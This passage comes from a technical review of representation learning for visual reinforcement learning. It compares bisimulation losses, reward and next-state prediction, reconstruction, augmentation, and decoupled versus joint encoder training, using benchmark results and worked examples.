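It also outperformed DBC, which suggests that the distance loss did not help. That comparison was loose, because Tomar and colleagues took DBC's scores from its original paper and the two agents used different prediction networks. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) was a more controlled study of DBC and four later methods that learn distances between states. DBC was consistently the worst across 14 tasks with pixels and 20 with body measurements. Plain SAC and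 DeepMDP were strong competitors, although RAP, one of the newer distance methods, did best on most pixel tasks.

To measure how well an encoder ignores noise, Luo and colleagues compared two average distances between latent states. P is the distance between observations that share a task state but have different noise, and N is the distance between observations drawn at random from the agent's experience. Their denoising factor is

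DF = (N − P) / (N + P)

The score is 1 when noise doesn't change the encoder's features (P = 0), and 0 when noise moves them as far as a random change of observation does.

They then trained separate encoders on the experience of one SAC agent, so that the policy's learning could not affect the result. An encoder trained only on a distance loss removed some noise, but less than one trained only to predict its next latent state. Adding a distance loss to next-state prediction generally didn't improve the results further. The inputs in all six tasks were body measurements and added random noise, so this experiment is indirect evidence about images.

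Normalising the features mattered more. On a difficult finger-turning task with noisy measurements, it raised DeepMDP's return from 168 to 926. The best distance method reached 917 with the same normalisation. On pixel tasks, most agents already normalised their features, and removing this step caused large drops in return.

One theoretical reason for the weak results is that DBC compares the rewards that followed the actions the agent took, while the original metric compares states under every action. An agent in a platform game that usually jumps at a gap when the background is black, but seldom when it is purple, earns different rewards in the same true state. The distance loss then pushes the two images apart, even though the original metric puts them at distance zero. Luo and colleagues show that such policy-specific distances may fail to remove noise even when the policy is optimal.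 In practice, the stored rewards also come from older policies, and the predictions of the next latent state contain errors.

The choice of videos may also have made earlier results look better. Much of the earlier work on these distances used greyscale videos, which Luo and colleagues found barely harder than plain backgrounds for SAC and DeepMDP. With new test videos, colour footage reduced return much more than greyscale footage did.

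### Reward prediction as a safeguard against collapse

Tomar and colleagues removed each of the two predictions in turn. Without next-state prediction, returns fell slightly on most tasks, most clearly on cartpole. Without reward prediction, the encoder collapsed and the agent did worse than with no auxiliary loss at all. The critic's loss could have prevented the collapse, but with distractors it was probably too noisy early in training.

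A contrastive version of next-state prediction prevented the collapse, but its returns were still far lower than those with reward prediction. The features must therefore contain the information needed for the task as well as avoid collapse.

When Tomar and colleagues replaced the small neural network that predicted reward with a single linear layer, returns dropped considerably. They attribute this to the linear predictor forcing the latent state to resemble the reward. In a running task, this favours the speed of the body over the joint angles that the actor needs to choose an action.

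Encoders can avoid collapse without reward prediction. Luo and colleagues trained them successfully on next-state prediction alone, and adding reward prediction improved noise removal only a little. Their implementation blocks gradients through the target features, whereas the loss as Tomar and colleagues write it lets the target move towards the prediction. *Quantized Representations Prevent Dimensional Collapse in Self-predictive RL* also uses only next-state prediction, and prevents collapse by restricting the features to discrete values.

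Predicting further ahead lowered the simple agent's returns on all six tasks, whereas the automated search described earlier had favoured losses spanning several steps when the visuals were unchanged. Training the next-state prediction to match the critic's value estimates also did worse than the original loss, probably because those estimates are unreliable early in training. On 25 Atari games without distractors, predicting reward and the next state brought little or no benefit.

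### Reconstruction amid videos and rare rewards

Dreamer, which reconstructs images, did well on plain backgrounds. With driving videos as backgrounds, it failed on some tasks and did worse than the simple agent on most. Adding full image reconstruction to the simple agent also lowered its returns. Because the rest of the agent stayed the same, this is more direct evidence against the reconstruction loss than the comparison with Dreamer.

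Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) reconstructs the image but tries to keep the background from reaching the policy. It divides the latent state into a task part and a distractor part, uses both to rebuild the image, and passes only the task part to the policy. TIA did moderately better than Dreamer but worse than the simple agent, although Tomar and colleagues again used published scores. The division assumes the task and the distractors develop independently, so it can fail when a distractor interacts with the task.

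Reconstruction was useful when rewards were rare. In the ball-in-cup task, an agent may go a long time without catching the ball. Until it does, constant features predict both the zero reward and the next latent state perfectly, so reward prediction doesn't prevent collapse. Tomar and colleagues restored good performance by reconstructing only the task-relevant objects on a black background. Kim and colleagues later got a similar benefit with Segmentation Dreamer.

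### Does cropping help because the robot is centred?

RAD, with random crops and no auxiliary loss, did better than the simple agent on all six tasks with driving videos. Adding the two predictions to an agent that already trained on crops gave about the same performance as RAD. So the predictions helped only without cropping. Li and colleagues found much the same for most auxiliary losses when the visuals were unchanged.

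Tomar and colleagues attribute the success of cropping to the camera, which always keeps the robot in the middle of the frame, so a crop removes only background. To test this, they moved the robot off centre or the camera further away. They report that performance dropped "drastically", but their normalised scores for cheetah running and walking show a smaller effect.

| Augmentation | Standard view | Robot off centre | Camera further away |
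|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| Random flip | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |

Cropping lost only 0.04 when the robot was moved off centre, well within the errors. It lost 0.11 when the camera was moved away, but flipping, which removes no background, also lost 0.04, so some of the drop may come from the robot being smaller in the image. Cropping's lead over flipping shrank from 0.07 to 0.01 with the robot off centre and to zero with the camera farther away. This fits the explanation, but the change is too small to establish it with errors this wide.

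The crop also leaves most of the background in place, since cutting a 100 by 100 pixel image to 84 by 84 keeps 71% of its area. Cropping may work with video backgrounds mainly because it shifts the image, as Laskin and colleagues had found with plain backgrounds.

### Predicting rewards further ahead

Next-state prediction has a weakness that reward prediction doesn't share: the encoder can keep a background that moves predictably without raising the loss.

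*Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops next-state prediction. Its method, CRESP, uses one image and a fixed list of future actions to predict the distribution of the rewards that follow. These rewards depend on the true state and the actions, so the background gives no information about them. The actions have to be fixed in advance because, if the policy chose each one from a new image, the background could influence the actions and, through them, the rewards.

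The reward sequence also contains information about how the body moves, since later rewards depend on later states. Wang and colleagues prove that using features that predict T rewards exactly reduces the optimal value by at most 2γᵀr̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is a limit on the size of the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount γ of 0.99, the value can't exceed 100, so this bound is informative only when T is at least about 69.

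An improved version, CRESP-T, was tested with unseen visuals on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite. After training in two environments with different background videos, it averaged 680 on new backgrounds, compared with 566 for DrQ, 533 for CURL and 186 for DBC. After training in one environment, CRESP-T averaged 454 and DrQ 499. Both methods use the same random cropping, so CRESP-T's advantage with two environments came from something other than augmentation, but that advantage depended on varied backgrounds in training. On unseen colours, CRESP-T scored 560 to DrQ's 350 after training in two environments, and 461 to 402 after training in one.

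### How VIBES works

Freed and colleagues keep next-state prediction but limit how much information the latent state can hold. Their method, VIBES, replaces the part of Dreamer that learns features and predictions. Its loss directly trains the encoder to group states by bisimulation, without requiring it to match distances.

The method has four networks for learning features, and each training round works as follows:

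1. The encoder reads all the images and actions so far and outputs 50 numbers, scaled so that the whole vector has length 1. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number, which gives the latent state z_t.
2. A reward model predicts the reward from z_t and the action.
3. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one, the action and a memory of earlier latent states.
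4. An adversary predicts the same next latent state, but it also sees the full history of images and actions.
5. The encoder, reward model and dynamics model update while the adversary stays fixed. The adversary then updates to improve its own prediction, with a higher learning rate than the encoder.

The actor and critic learn from sequences that the dynamics model imagines, as in Dreamer, and their gradients do not reach the encoder.

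Leaving out the weights on its terms, the training objective, which VIBES maximises, is

J = Σ_t [ ln p(r_t | z_t, a_t) + ln p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − ln q(z_t | history) ]

The reward term is high when the latent state contains everything needed to predict the reward, a property called reward sufficiency. The other two terms compare the dynamics model p with the adversary q to measure dynamics sufficiency, which means that the full history doesn't help predict the next latent state once the current one is known.

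Suppose the latent state records where a ball is but not how fast it moves. The adversary sees earlier images, which reveal the speed, so it can predict the next latent state better than the dynamics model can. If the adversary assigns a probability density of 0.8 to the actual outcome and the dynamics model assigns 0.2, the two terms add up to ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. If the latent state also records the speed, the two densities match and the sum is zero. If the outcome is unpredictable even from the full history, both networks predict it equally badly and the encoder incurs no penalty.

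A collapsed encoder would also bring the sum to zero, because both networks could then predict a constant. Reward prediction has to prevent collapse here too.

### What makes VIBES discard the background

Freed and colleagues prove that the objective can be written as C − Δ − M. C is a constant, Δ is the information about rewards and next latent states that the history contains but the latent state lacks, and M is the error of the reward and dynamics models. If the training data cover all histories and actions, and an encoder can bring Δ and M to zero, then every optimal solution groups histories by a bisimulation.

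An encoder with Δ = 0 is not necessarily robust. One that kept the entire history, background included, would have Δ = 0, like the grouping that puts every state in its own group. The guarantee also requires exact sufficiency, which the VIBES encoder can't reach in any task where the reward depends on the state, because the noise makes every latent state possible, even if very unlikely, after every history.

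The latent state's fixed length and added noise create a bottleneck that pushes the encoder to discard information. They make nearby vectors hard to tell apart, which limits how much each one can convey. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, such a state of 50 numbers can carry at most about 190 bits, compared with about 169,000 in an uncompressed 84 by 84 colour image. Recording a video frame in detail would leave too little room for what the task requires. But 190 bits could hold the cheetah's 17 positions and velocities at 8 bits each, with room left for a rough description of the scene. The bottleneck therefore favours dropping the background but does not force the encoder to drop all of it, so experiments have to show whether it does.

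### Results on held-out videos

Freed and colleagues trained agents on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite at its easiest level, with background videos, colour changes and camera movement all active. They used four videos as backgrounds for training and four others for testing. The table gives the average return after 500,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Average return | Source of the score |
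|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 | New runs |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 ± 27 | New runs |
| HRSSM (Dreamer with masking and a bisimulation loss) | 599 ± 58 | New runs |
| CoRe (contrastive next-state prediction) | 586 ± 38 | Earlier paper |
| VIBES with reconstruction instead of the adversary | 417 ± 49 | New runs |
| CURL | 391 ± 22 | Earlier paper |
| DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer | 277 ± 10 | New runs |
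| SAC with RAD | 270 ± 55 | Earlier paper |
| DBC | 68 ± 12 | New runs |

The comparisons between versions of VIBES are the most informative because the versions share most of their design. Removing the reconstruction term, which left only reward and next-state prediction, raised the average from 417 to 606. Adding the adversary raised it by another 95. The version without the adversary is similar in approach to the simple agent of Tomar and colleagues, and it roughly tied with HRSSM.

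VIBES beat DreamerV3 by 424, but its reconstruction version also beat DreamerV3, by 140, so the objective alone does not explain the lead. VIBES and DreamerV3 also differ in their encoders and in the form of the latent state. Comparisons with the copied scores for CURL, CoRe and RAD require similar caution, because small differences in code or set-up can affect those scores.

On the walking task, VIBES scored 574, significantly below CoRe at 744 and CURL at 678. The reconstruction version scored 639 on that task, and on the running cheetah task it scored 469, nearly matching VIBES at 489. Freed and colleagues leave open why reconstruction stays competitive on some tasks.

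VIBES succeeded most clearly on the reacher task, where it scored 930 and the best method from outside the study scored 598. The agent's actions never move the target that the arm has to touch, so a loss that concentrates on what the agent controls can miss the target. Reward prediction has to account for it because the reward depends on the target's position. The version without the adversary scored 925, so the adversary was not responsible for this success.

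Freed and colleagues suggest that the adversary matters most when images hide part of the true state, for example when a moving background blends with the robot. In a fully visible, deterministic scene, the current latent state can in principle predict the next one as well as the full history can, in which case the adversary doesn't help.

### Robot tasks and a test of the features

Realistic ManiSkill places a simulated robot arm in front of photographed indoor scenes. Each episode uses one of 88 scenes as a fixed background. Training and testing use the same scenes, so this is an easier test of robustness than the held-out videos. The table shows returns after about 100,000 training updates, with 95% confidence intervals.

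| Agent | Learned parameters | Lift a cube | Turn a faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 ± 69 | 757 ± 76 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 1.4 million | 509 ± 81 | 365 ± 261 |
| DreamerV3, large | 10.5 million | 607 ± 10 | 851 ± 70 |
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 million | 435 ± 87 | 105 ± 27 |
| TIA (earlier paper) | 13.8 million | 274 ± 196 | 47 ± 26 |

The large DreamerV3 had a higher average than VIBES on both tasks, but with six runs per agent neither difference was statistically significant. It also had three times as many parameters as VIBES and used about twice as many interactions with the environment. The small DreamerV3 did much worse, which fits the idea that reconstruction needs extra capacity for the background. Freed and colleagues didn't test a DreamerV3 the size of VIBES, so the experiment can't show how much smaller a reconstructing agent could be before it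 fell behind.

The adversary made training more reliable on the faucet task. Without it, two of the six runs failed to learn, which explains the wide interval in the table.

To find out what the latent states contain, the researchers encoded 5,000 frames from each trained agent and found each frame's five nearest neighbours in latent space among frames from other episodes. In the cube task, 8.0% of these neighbours shared the frame's background under VIBES and 40.9% under the large DreamerV3. In the faucet task, the figures were 5.6% and 41.0%. If the background had no influence, about 1.1% would match.

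VIBES therefore removed most, but not all, of the background's influence. Identifying one of 88 scenes takes fewer than 7 bits, so the bottleneck has room for that information. The result also shows that a policy can do well with features organised partly by background, at least when it has trained on those backgrounds. Neither agent has been tested in an unfamiliar room.

A related analysis of the reacher combined ten arm movements with ten background videos. The latent states changed with the movement but hardly with the video. The nearest neighbours of a frame often showed the arm in the same pose relative to the target, sometimes with the arm and target rotated together. These scenes require the same joint movements, so the encoder had apparently merged states that are physically different but equivalent for the task.

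### The cost of serving one reward

An encoder that keeps only the information relevant to one reward may lack what another reward needs. Zhang and colleagues prove that features which match the bisimulation metric contain everything that influences the original reward, directly or through later states. These features can therefore support a new reward that depends on the same things or fewer. In their experiments, an encoder trained for walking also worked for standing and running without further training. The researchers note that it would not work for picking up objects, because objects don't affect the walking reward and so the encoder isn't trained to represent them.

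In the reacher task, for example, if the encoder has dropped the overall rotation of the arm and target, it can't support a new task that rewards pointing the arm towards the top of the image, even though the robot and scene are the same. A reconstruction loss would have kept that information, along with much that neither task needs.

Freed and colleagues accept that the features must be relearned when the reward changes. This suits a robot with one fixed job and a small network. Large world models such as DreamerV4 instead learn from unlabelled video before they are given a task. This keeps more information available for later rewards but requires much larger networks and datasets.

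## Training the encoder with the policy or apart from it

Most of the agents described so far use joint training, in which the reward-based losses and the auxiliary loss update the same encoder. One alternative is to stop the reward gradient before it reaches the encoder, so that only the auxiliary loss trains the encoder while the actor and critic learn from its features. Another is to train the encoder beforehand on stored images, then freeze it or use it as a starting point.

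Training the encoder separately from the policy can match joint training, and it is most useful when rewards are rare or the encoder is large. It fails when the encoder can satisfy the auxiliary loss without recording something the reward depends on. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests with the same visuals as training, so it is unclear which approach works better under a visual shift.

### Augmented Temporal Contrast

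Early attempts to train the encoder apart from the policy fell short. The alternating autoencoder of Yarats and colleagues never matched an agent that received exact measurements, and CURL's encoder did poorly on the running cheetah when trained with the contrastive loss alone. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021) introduced Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), a loss that could replace the reward gradient in most of their tests. ATC resembles CURL's loss, but it matches an observation with a later one from the same episode instead of with another crop of the same observation.

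Each update of the encoder works as follows:

1. The agent draws a batch of observations o_t from recent experience, each with the observation o_{t+k} from k steps later, and shifts the images at random.
2. The encoder and a linear layer turn o_t into a short code c_t.
3. A small network h estimates how the code will change, which gives the prediction p_t = c_t + h(c_t).
4. Momentum copies of the encoder and the linear layer turn o_{t+k} into a target code c̄_{t+k}.
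5. The contrastive loss trains the network to pick out the right target from all the targets in the batch.

The loss is InfoNCE again, with a learned matrix W:

L_ATC = −log [ exp(p_tᵀ W c̄_{t+k}) / Σ_j exp(p_tᵀ W c̄_j) ]

It contains neither rewards nor actions. Stooke and colleagues tried adding actions, but this brought no strong improvement at first.

The agent shares only the convolutional layers with ATC. In the control tasks, the agent's own dense layers compress the convolutional output into 50 numbers, and the reward-based losses train these dense layers. The reward can therefore influence which convolutional features the policy uses, but it can't restore information the convolutional layers have dropped.

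### Results by benchmark

Stooke and colleagues compared this agent with an end-to-end agent, whose encoder learns only from the reward-based losses. They measured learning speed and return on all three benchmarks with unchanged visuals.

| Benchmark | Algorithm | Encoder trained by ATC alone, compared with end-to-end training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite, 6 tasks | SAC with random shifts | Equal or better on all six |
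| DeepMind Lab, 2 kinds of 3D level | PPO with memory | Equal or better, after adjustments to the ATC training |
| Atari, 8 games | PPO | About equal in five games, worse in the others |

Among the control tasks, the ATC agent showed its clearest gain in a version of cartpole that gives reward only once the pole is upright, mastering the task much sooner. The cheetah running task required two encoder updates for every policy update instead of one.

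In one kind of DeepMind Lab level, the agent must find a goal in a maze. The goal is rarely in view, so ordinary ATC seldom trained on images of it and did slightly worse than end-to-end training. Stooke and colleagues then sampled each observation in proportion to 1 + R, where R is the discounted sum of absolute rewards that followed it. An observation with R = 9 is therefore sampled ten times as often as one with R = 0. With this change ATC did better than end-to-end training, but the encoder was no longer independent of the reward, which now affected how often it trained on each image.

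The other kind of level is a game of laser tag, in which the agent often sees opponents but rarely hits one by chance. The end-to-end agent's average score stayed at zero. ATC still learned useful features, and doubling its updates improved the score further.

Training the encoder separately with ATC fell short on Atari, most of all in Breakout and Space Invaders. Joint training with ATC improved on end-to-end training in both games. In Space Invaders, it also helped to use ATC only to initialize the encoder, with data from 100,000 steps of random play. In the laser tag and maze levels, too, separate training at best roughly matched joint training with ATC. These experiments show that an encoder can often be trained well without the reward gradient, but they provide little evidence that the reward gradient is harmful.

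### When the gradients conflict

The main argument against joint training is that the two losses may pull the encoder's weights in different directions. Suppose the encoder has two weights, the gradient of the reward-based loss is (1, 0) and the gradient of the auxiliary loss is (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1. Training moves the weights against the combined gradient, and for a small step the drop in the reward-based loss is proportional to

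(1, 0) · [(1, 0) + λ(−0.6, 0.8)] = 1 − 0.6λ

| Auxiliary weight λ | Combined gradient | Progress on the reward-based loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.7 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 1.6) | −0.2 |

With equal weights, the auxiliary loss cuts progress on reward by 60%. Doubling the auxiliary weight makes each step increase the reward-based loss. Progress on reward falls to zero when the auxiliary weight λ is 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

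A search like that of Li and colleagues can tune λ, but the best value may change during training. If the reward gradient shrinks to (0.5, 0) as the critic improves, equal weights give a combined gradient of (−0.1, 0.8), which already reverses progress. This may be why Stooke and colleagues found that reducing ATC training over time helped on Atari.

When the reward gradient is blocked, only the auxiliary loss trains the encoder, so the conflict between the two is resolved in favour of the auxiliary loss. The actor and critic then have to adapt to whatever features result, but a noisy reward gradient can no longer disturb the encoder.

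In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) investigated whether the cosine between the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses shows when the auxiliary loss is helping. In the example the cosine is −0.6, so a rule that accepts only positive values would skip the auxiliary gradient for that step. They prove that their approach converges to points where the gradient of the main loss is zero. This prevents the auxiliary loss from determining where training ends, but such a point may not be a good solution.

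*Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that requiring a positive cosine between the auxiliary and reward gradients may not always be best. The reward gradient can be a poor reference, especially early in training, when it is mostly noise. When rewards are rare, the auxiliary loss may be most valuable just when the cosine is least informative.

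On Pong, Shelhamer and colleagues found that an auxiliary loss for inferring the action from successive images failed when used for pretraining but improved on the baseline when optimized jointly with the policy. They conclude that applying the auxiliary loss to images the current policy encounters helped more than any interference between the two objectives hurt.

### What value learning adds to the features

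Blocking the reward gradient removes whatever value learning would have contributed to the encoder. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analysed this contribution mathematically. They start with an agent that follows a fixed policy and stores a separate value for each state. Temporal-difference learning shrinks the error in those values according to

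V_t − V = exp(−t(I − γP)) (V_0 − V)

where V_t is the estimate after training time t, V the true value, I the identity matrix, and P the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another. The error is a mixture of patterns across the states, the eigenvectors of P. A pattern with eigenvalue μ shrinks at the rate 1 − γμ.

Suppose the agent moves between two rooms and has a 5% chance of changing rooms at each step. A pattern that is +1 in one room and −1 in the other has μ = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, an error with this pattern shrinks at a rate of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. An error whose pattern has μ = 0, meaning its average at the next step is zero from any state, shrinks at a rate of 1. At t = 5, 39% of the first error remains but only 0.7% of the second. The values therefore still distinguish the rooms after most other errors have gone, even if there is no reward anywhere. Training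 on complete returns would shrink both errors equally, so the values would not learn to distinguish the rooms in this way.

A deep agent computes value as the product of features and weights, V = Φw. When rewards are rare, it can predict values near zero by shrinking w, which leaves almost no gradient for the features. Lyle and Rowland show that training the same features to support many value predictions avoids this problem. The features then align with the slowly shrinking patterns, which reflect how states follow one another. But without any reward, the features also shrink towards zero, so the encoder may collapse.

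Their remedy is to add auxiliary tasks that predict the return under many randomly generated reward functions. These tasks provide nonzero prediction targets, and the theory shows that the features then converge without collapsing.

The proofs make the strong assumptions that the number of predictions is unlimited, that their weights w stay fixed at random starting values, that P has real eigenvalues of different sizes, and that training follows the average update exactly, without sampling noise. When Lyle and Rowland let the weights change in a small grid world, the features first resembled a slowly varying pattern but later converged to a rapidly varying one, which the fixed-weight theory doesn't predict. The analysis also covers only auxiliary tasks that predict values, not reconstruction or contrastive losses.

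Lyle and Rowland tested the idea on Atari with Double DQN, a value-learning agent. Random reward functions generally helped when rewards were rare, especially in Montezuma's Revenge. They also improved results in games with frequent rewards, which Lyle and Rowland had not expected, though training was unstable in Seaquest. The tests measured return with unchanged visuals. The theory doesn't cover visual shift either, because it lets each state's features change independently and doesn't model a network that must process unfamiliar images.

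The analysis suggests that in joint training, the reward gradient can train the encoder to represent long-term consequences but may contribute little while rewards are absent. The ATC results in laser tag and cartpole are consistent with this.

### Predicting the next latent state without the reward gradient

Training the encoder separately is riskier with a self-prediction loss, because the encoder no longer receives the reward gradient that would prevent collapse. In *JEPA for RL*, Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer (2025) compared four arrangements on a cartpole task with unchanged visuals, using PPO and five runs per arrangement.

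| What trains the encoder | Result within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward-based losses only | Some learning, then a plateau |
| Reward-based losses and self-prediction | Fastest learning and no plateau |
| Self-prediction only | Collapse and no improvement in return |
| Self-prediction and a bonus for varied features | No collapse, but slow learning |

The last row shows that preventing collapse is not enough to make separate training competitive. ATC's false matches prevent collapse, but they don't guarantee useful features either.

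Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made separate training work by including the reward among the encoder's predictions. The encoder in their agent, MR.Q, also learns to predict the next latent state and whether the episode ends. The actor and critic learn from the encoder's features but send no gradients back to it. The encoder that supplies these features is updated only at intervals, so the inputs to the actor and critic stay fixed between updates. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) uses the same training method.

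Fujimoto and colleagues prove that an encoder trained apart from the policy can support the true value function if its features and the action determine the expected reward and the distribution of the next features. Under the same condition, there is also an optimal policy based on these features. The condition closely resembles bisimulation, and the guarantee holds only when the predictions of reward and next features are exact. An auxiliary loss without rewards offers no comparable guarantee.

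Removing the predictions and training the encoder end-to-end with the critic lowered average return on 28 visual control tasks by 70 points out of 1,000. On Atari, it lowered the score by 78 percentage points, where 100% is human level. These tests used unchanged visuals. They show that the predictions helped, but not that blocking the reward gradient did, because no version kept the predictions while training the encoder end-to-end with the critic.

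### The same loss can help or harm

*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* offers a warning against expecting one arrangement to suit every task. Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, developed REPPO, an agent that trains a critic on fresh experience from the current policy. Its critic has an encoder φ that processes a state and an action together. An auxiliary loss trains this encoder to predict its own next output:

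L_aux = ‖f(φ(x_t, a_t)) − φ(x_{t+1}, a_{t+1})‖²

Here x_t is the state, a_t the action and f a small prediction network. The critic's loss and L_aux update the encoder jointly.

In an ablation on simulated control tasks, the auxiliary loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others, so its average effect was small. It became more useful when the researchers cut the experience per training round from 131,072 steps to 32,768.

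Voelcker and colleagues conjecture that self-prediction helps the critic retain information when the reward carries little information about what matters, but interferes when the reward is already informative enough. The ablation only switched the loss on, at its default weight of 1, or off, so a smaller weight might have avoided some of the harm.

The control agents learned from measurements instead of images, and the ablation measured return, not robustness to visual shift. The ablation is still relevant to image encoders because the conflict between losses doesn't depend on the type of input. The balance may differ, though, because features are usually harder to learn from pixels, which leaves more room for an auxiliary loss to help. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* also found that common losses such as reward prediction could be very harmful when the inputs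 were measurements.

### Attempts at a middle way

The case for separation is stronger with large encoders. In *Stabilizing Visual Reinforcement Learning via Asymmetric Interactive Cooperation*, Zhai, Peng and colleagues (2023) replaced a four-layer encoder with ResNet-18, a much larger image network, in a simulated driving task and got lower returns. To find out why, they measured how much the encoder's gradient steps oscillated by dividing their total length by the length of their sum. Two equal steps in the same direction score 1, while steps of 1 forwards and 0.9 back score 1.9/0.1 = 19. ResNet-18 oscillated far more under reinforcement learning than the small encoder did, and far more than when it was trained to classify images.

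Their method keeps the reward gradient away from the large encoder but passes on some of its information. Each cycle has four steps:

1. A slowly updated copy of the large encoder receives small extra layers, and the reward-based losses train only those layers.
2. Auxiliary losses train the large encoder to predict the reward, the next latent state and the next image. A transfer loss also trains it to reproduce the relative distances between latent states in the copy.
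3. The large encoder freezes while SAC trains the actor and critic on its features.
4. The agent collects new experience with the improved policy.

If the copy places two images twice as far apart as an average pair, the transfer loss encourages the large encoder to do the same after a linear transformation. These distances matter because the copy has learned from the expected return, which the auxiliary losses don't include.

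In the driving task, plain SAC failed with a ResNet-18 encoder, and adding the auxiliary losses in joint training helped only slightly. Training the encoder and policy in separate phases improved performance greatly, and adding the transfer loss improved it further. This suggests that the reward gradient had destabilised the large encoder but also contained useful information.

Zhai and colleagues also compared ways to train the encoder separately from the policy. An encoder trained in advance on random driving gave erratic results. Alternating between encoder and policy at every step kept the training data current, but the features shifted while the policy was learning from them. Alternating between long phases of encoder training and policy training worked best.

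In a maze task based on the game Doom, all agents used ResNet-18. The new method averaged 1,686, compared with 1,361 for DrQ and 1,026 for DeepMDP, but its scores had a standard deviation of 1,283. Neither the driving nor the Doom experiment tested agents on visuals withheld from training, so both measured learning and return.

A simpler compromise keeps both losses on one encoder but changes the order of the updates. Nafi and Hsu (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, call their method RAIR. It minimises

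L_RAIR = 1 − cos(z, z̃)

where z comes from the original image and z̃ from an altered copy. The loss sends no gradient through z̃. RAIR has no momentum encoder, false matches or additional networks, and relies on the reward-based losses to prevent collapse. The auxiliary update comes first and the PPO update second. Nafi and Hsu argue that the opposite order leaves the policy misaligned with the features. Since the two updates alternate throughout training, the order mainly determines which one comes last before the agent collects new experience.

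The agents trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and were tested on the full range of levels. The table gives the average return on test levels over five runs per game, scaled so that plain PPO scores 100. DrAC uses altered images to regularise the policy and value estimates, while SODA matches the representations of original and altered images using a momentum encoder and additional networks.

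| Augmentation | DrAC | CURL | SODA | RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 136.0 | 125.1 | 131.8 | 134.0 |
| Colour changes | 119.3 | 138.3 | 129.8 | 140.4 |
| Greyscale | 95.0 | 141.1 | 136.8 | 130.9 |
| Blanked-out patches | 109.2 | 119.0 | 113.2 | 127.4 |

RAIR had the highest average over the four augmentations, but its lead over CURL was small (133.2 against 130.9). These results measure generalisation, but they don't isolate visual shift because Procgen levels differ in layout as well as appearance. Nafi and Hsu don't report testing the reverse update order, so the order may not have contributed to RAIR's success.

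*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents OG-SPR, an agent that trains its encoder jointly on the critic's loss and three auxiliary losses. Like SAC+AE, it blocks the actor's gradient from reaching the encoder. The auxiliary losses train the agent to predict the next image, the next five latent states and the rewards over the next few steps. Two linear layers, called adapters, let the features support self-prediction without having to satisfy its objective directly.

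On 28 control tasks with unchanged visuals, OG-SPR averaged 626 after 500,000 steps, compared with 599 for MR.Q. Without the adapters it averaged 597, so the additional losses alone did not beat MR.Q. Removing the adapters also lowered the score relative to DrQ-v2, the successor to DrQ, from 5.05 to 3.73, but this measure magnifies differences on hard tasks where DrQ-v2 scores almost nothing. Liu and colleagues chose the self-prediction weight on two tasks and kept all the loss weights fixed, which they acknowledge may not suit every task.

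### What a separate encoder can miss

An encoder can satisfy its auxiliary loss without giving the policy the information it needs. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, so the policy needs to know where the ball is. When Stooke and colleagues examined an encoder that performed poorly, its activity centred on the paddle, which was enough to tell many frames apart. Training with random shifts and false matches from neighbouring time steps moved the activity towards the ball, where the end-to-end encoder's activity was also concentrated. Neighbouring frames are hard to tell apart without tracking small movements.

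Such failures occurred even when the auxiliary loss was low. Most of the pretrained ATC encoders picked the true match more than 90% of the time, but across environments this accuracy did not correlate strongly with the agent's later performance. Random shifts often made the matching less accurate while improving the policy.

Pretraining data can make separate training look more reliable than it is for an agent that starts from nothing. Stooke and colleagues also trained encoders on demonstrations from partly trained agents and then froze them. Of the losses they tested, only ATC matched or beat end-to-end training on all four control tasks. But the demonstrations already contained the situations a competent policy encounters, and an agent that starts from nothing has no such data. The erratic results from random driving are a better guide to how well separate training would work for that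 agent.

Pretraining is more attractive when several tasks can share the encoder. One frozen ATC encoder, trained on four control environments, supported efficient learning in four others, including some with bodies that were not in its training data. On Atari, training one encoder on eight games together reduced performance in three of them, and a wider encoder recovered part of the lost performance. A shared encoder therefore needs enough capacity to represent the details each task requires.

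Training the encoder separately can also permanently discard details the policy needs. Suppose eating red fruit gives a reward of 1, eating green fruit gives a reward of −1, and both are equally common. If an auxiliary loss with random recolouring gives the two fruits the same latent state, a policy can average at most 0 per fruit encountered. A policy that could distinguish them would eat only the red fruit and average 0.5. In joint training, the critic's loss pushes the encoder to keep the colours apart, but blocking the gradient removes that pressure, so the policy can't recover the distinction however long it trains.

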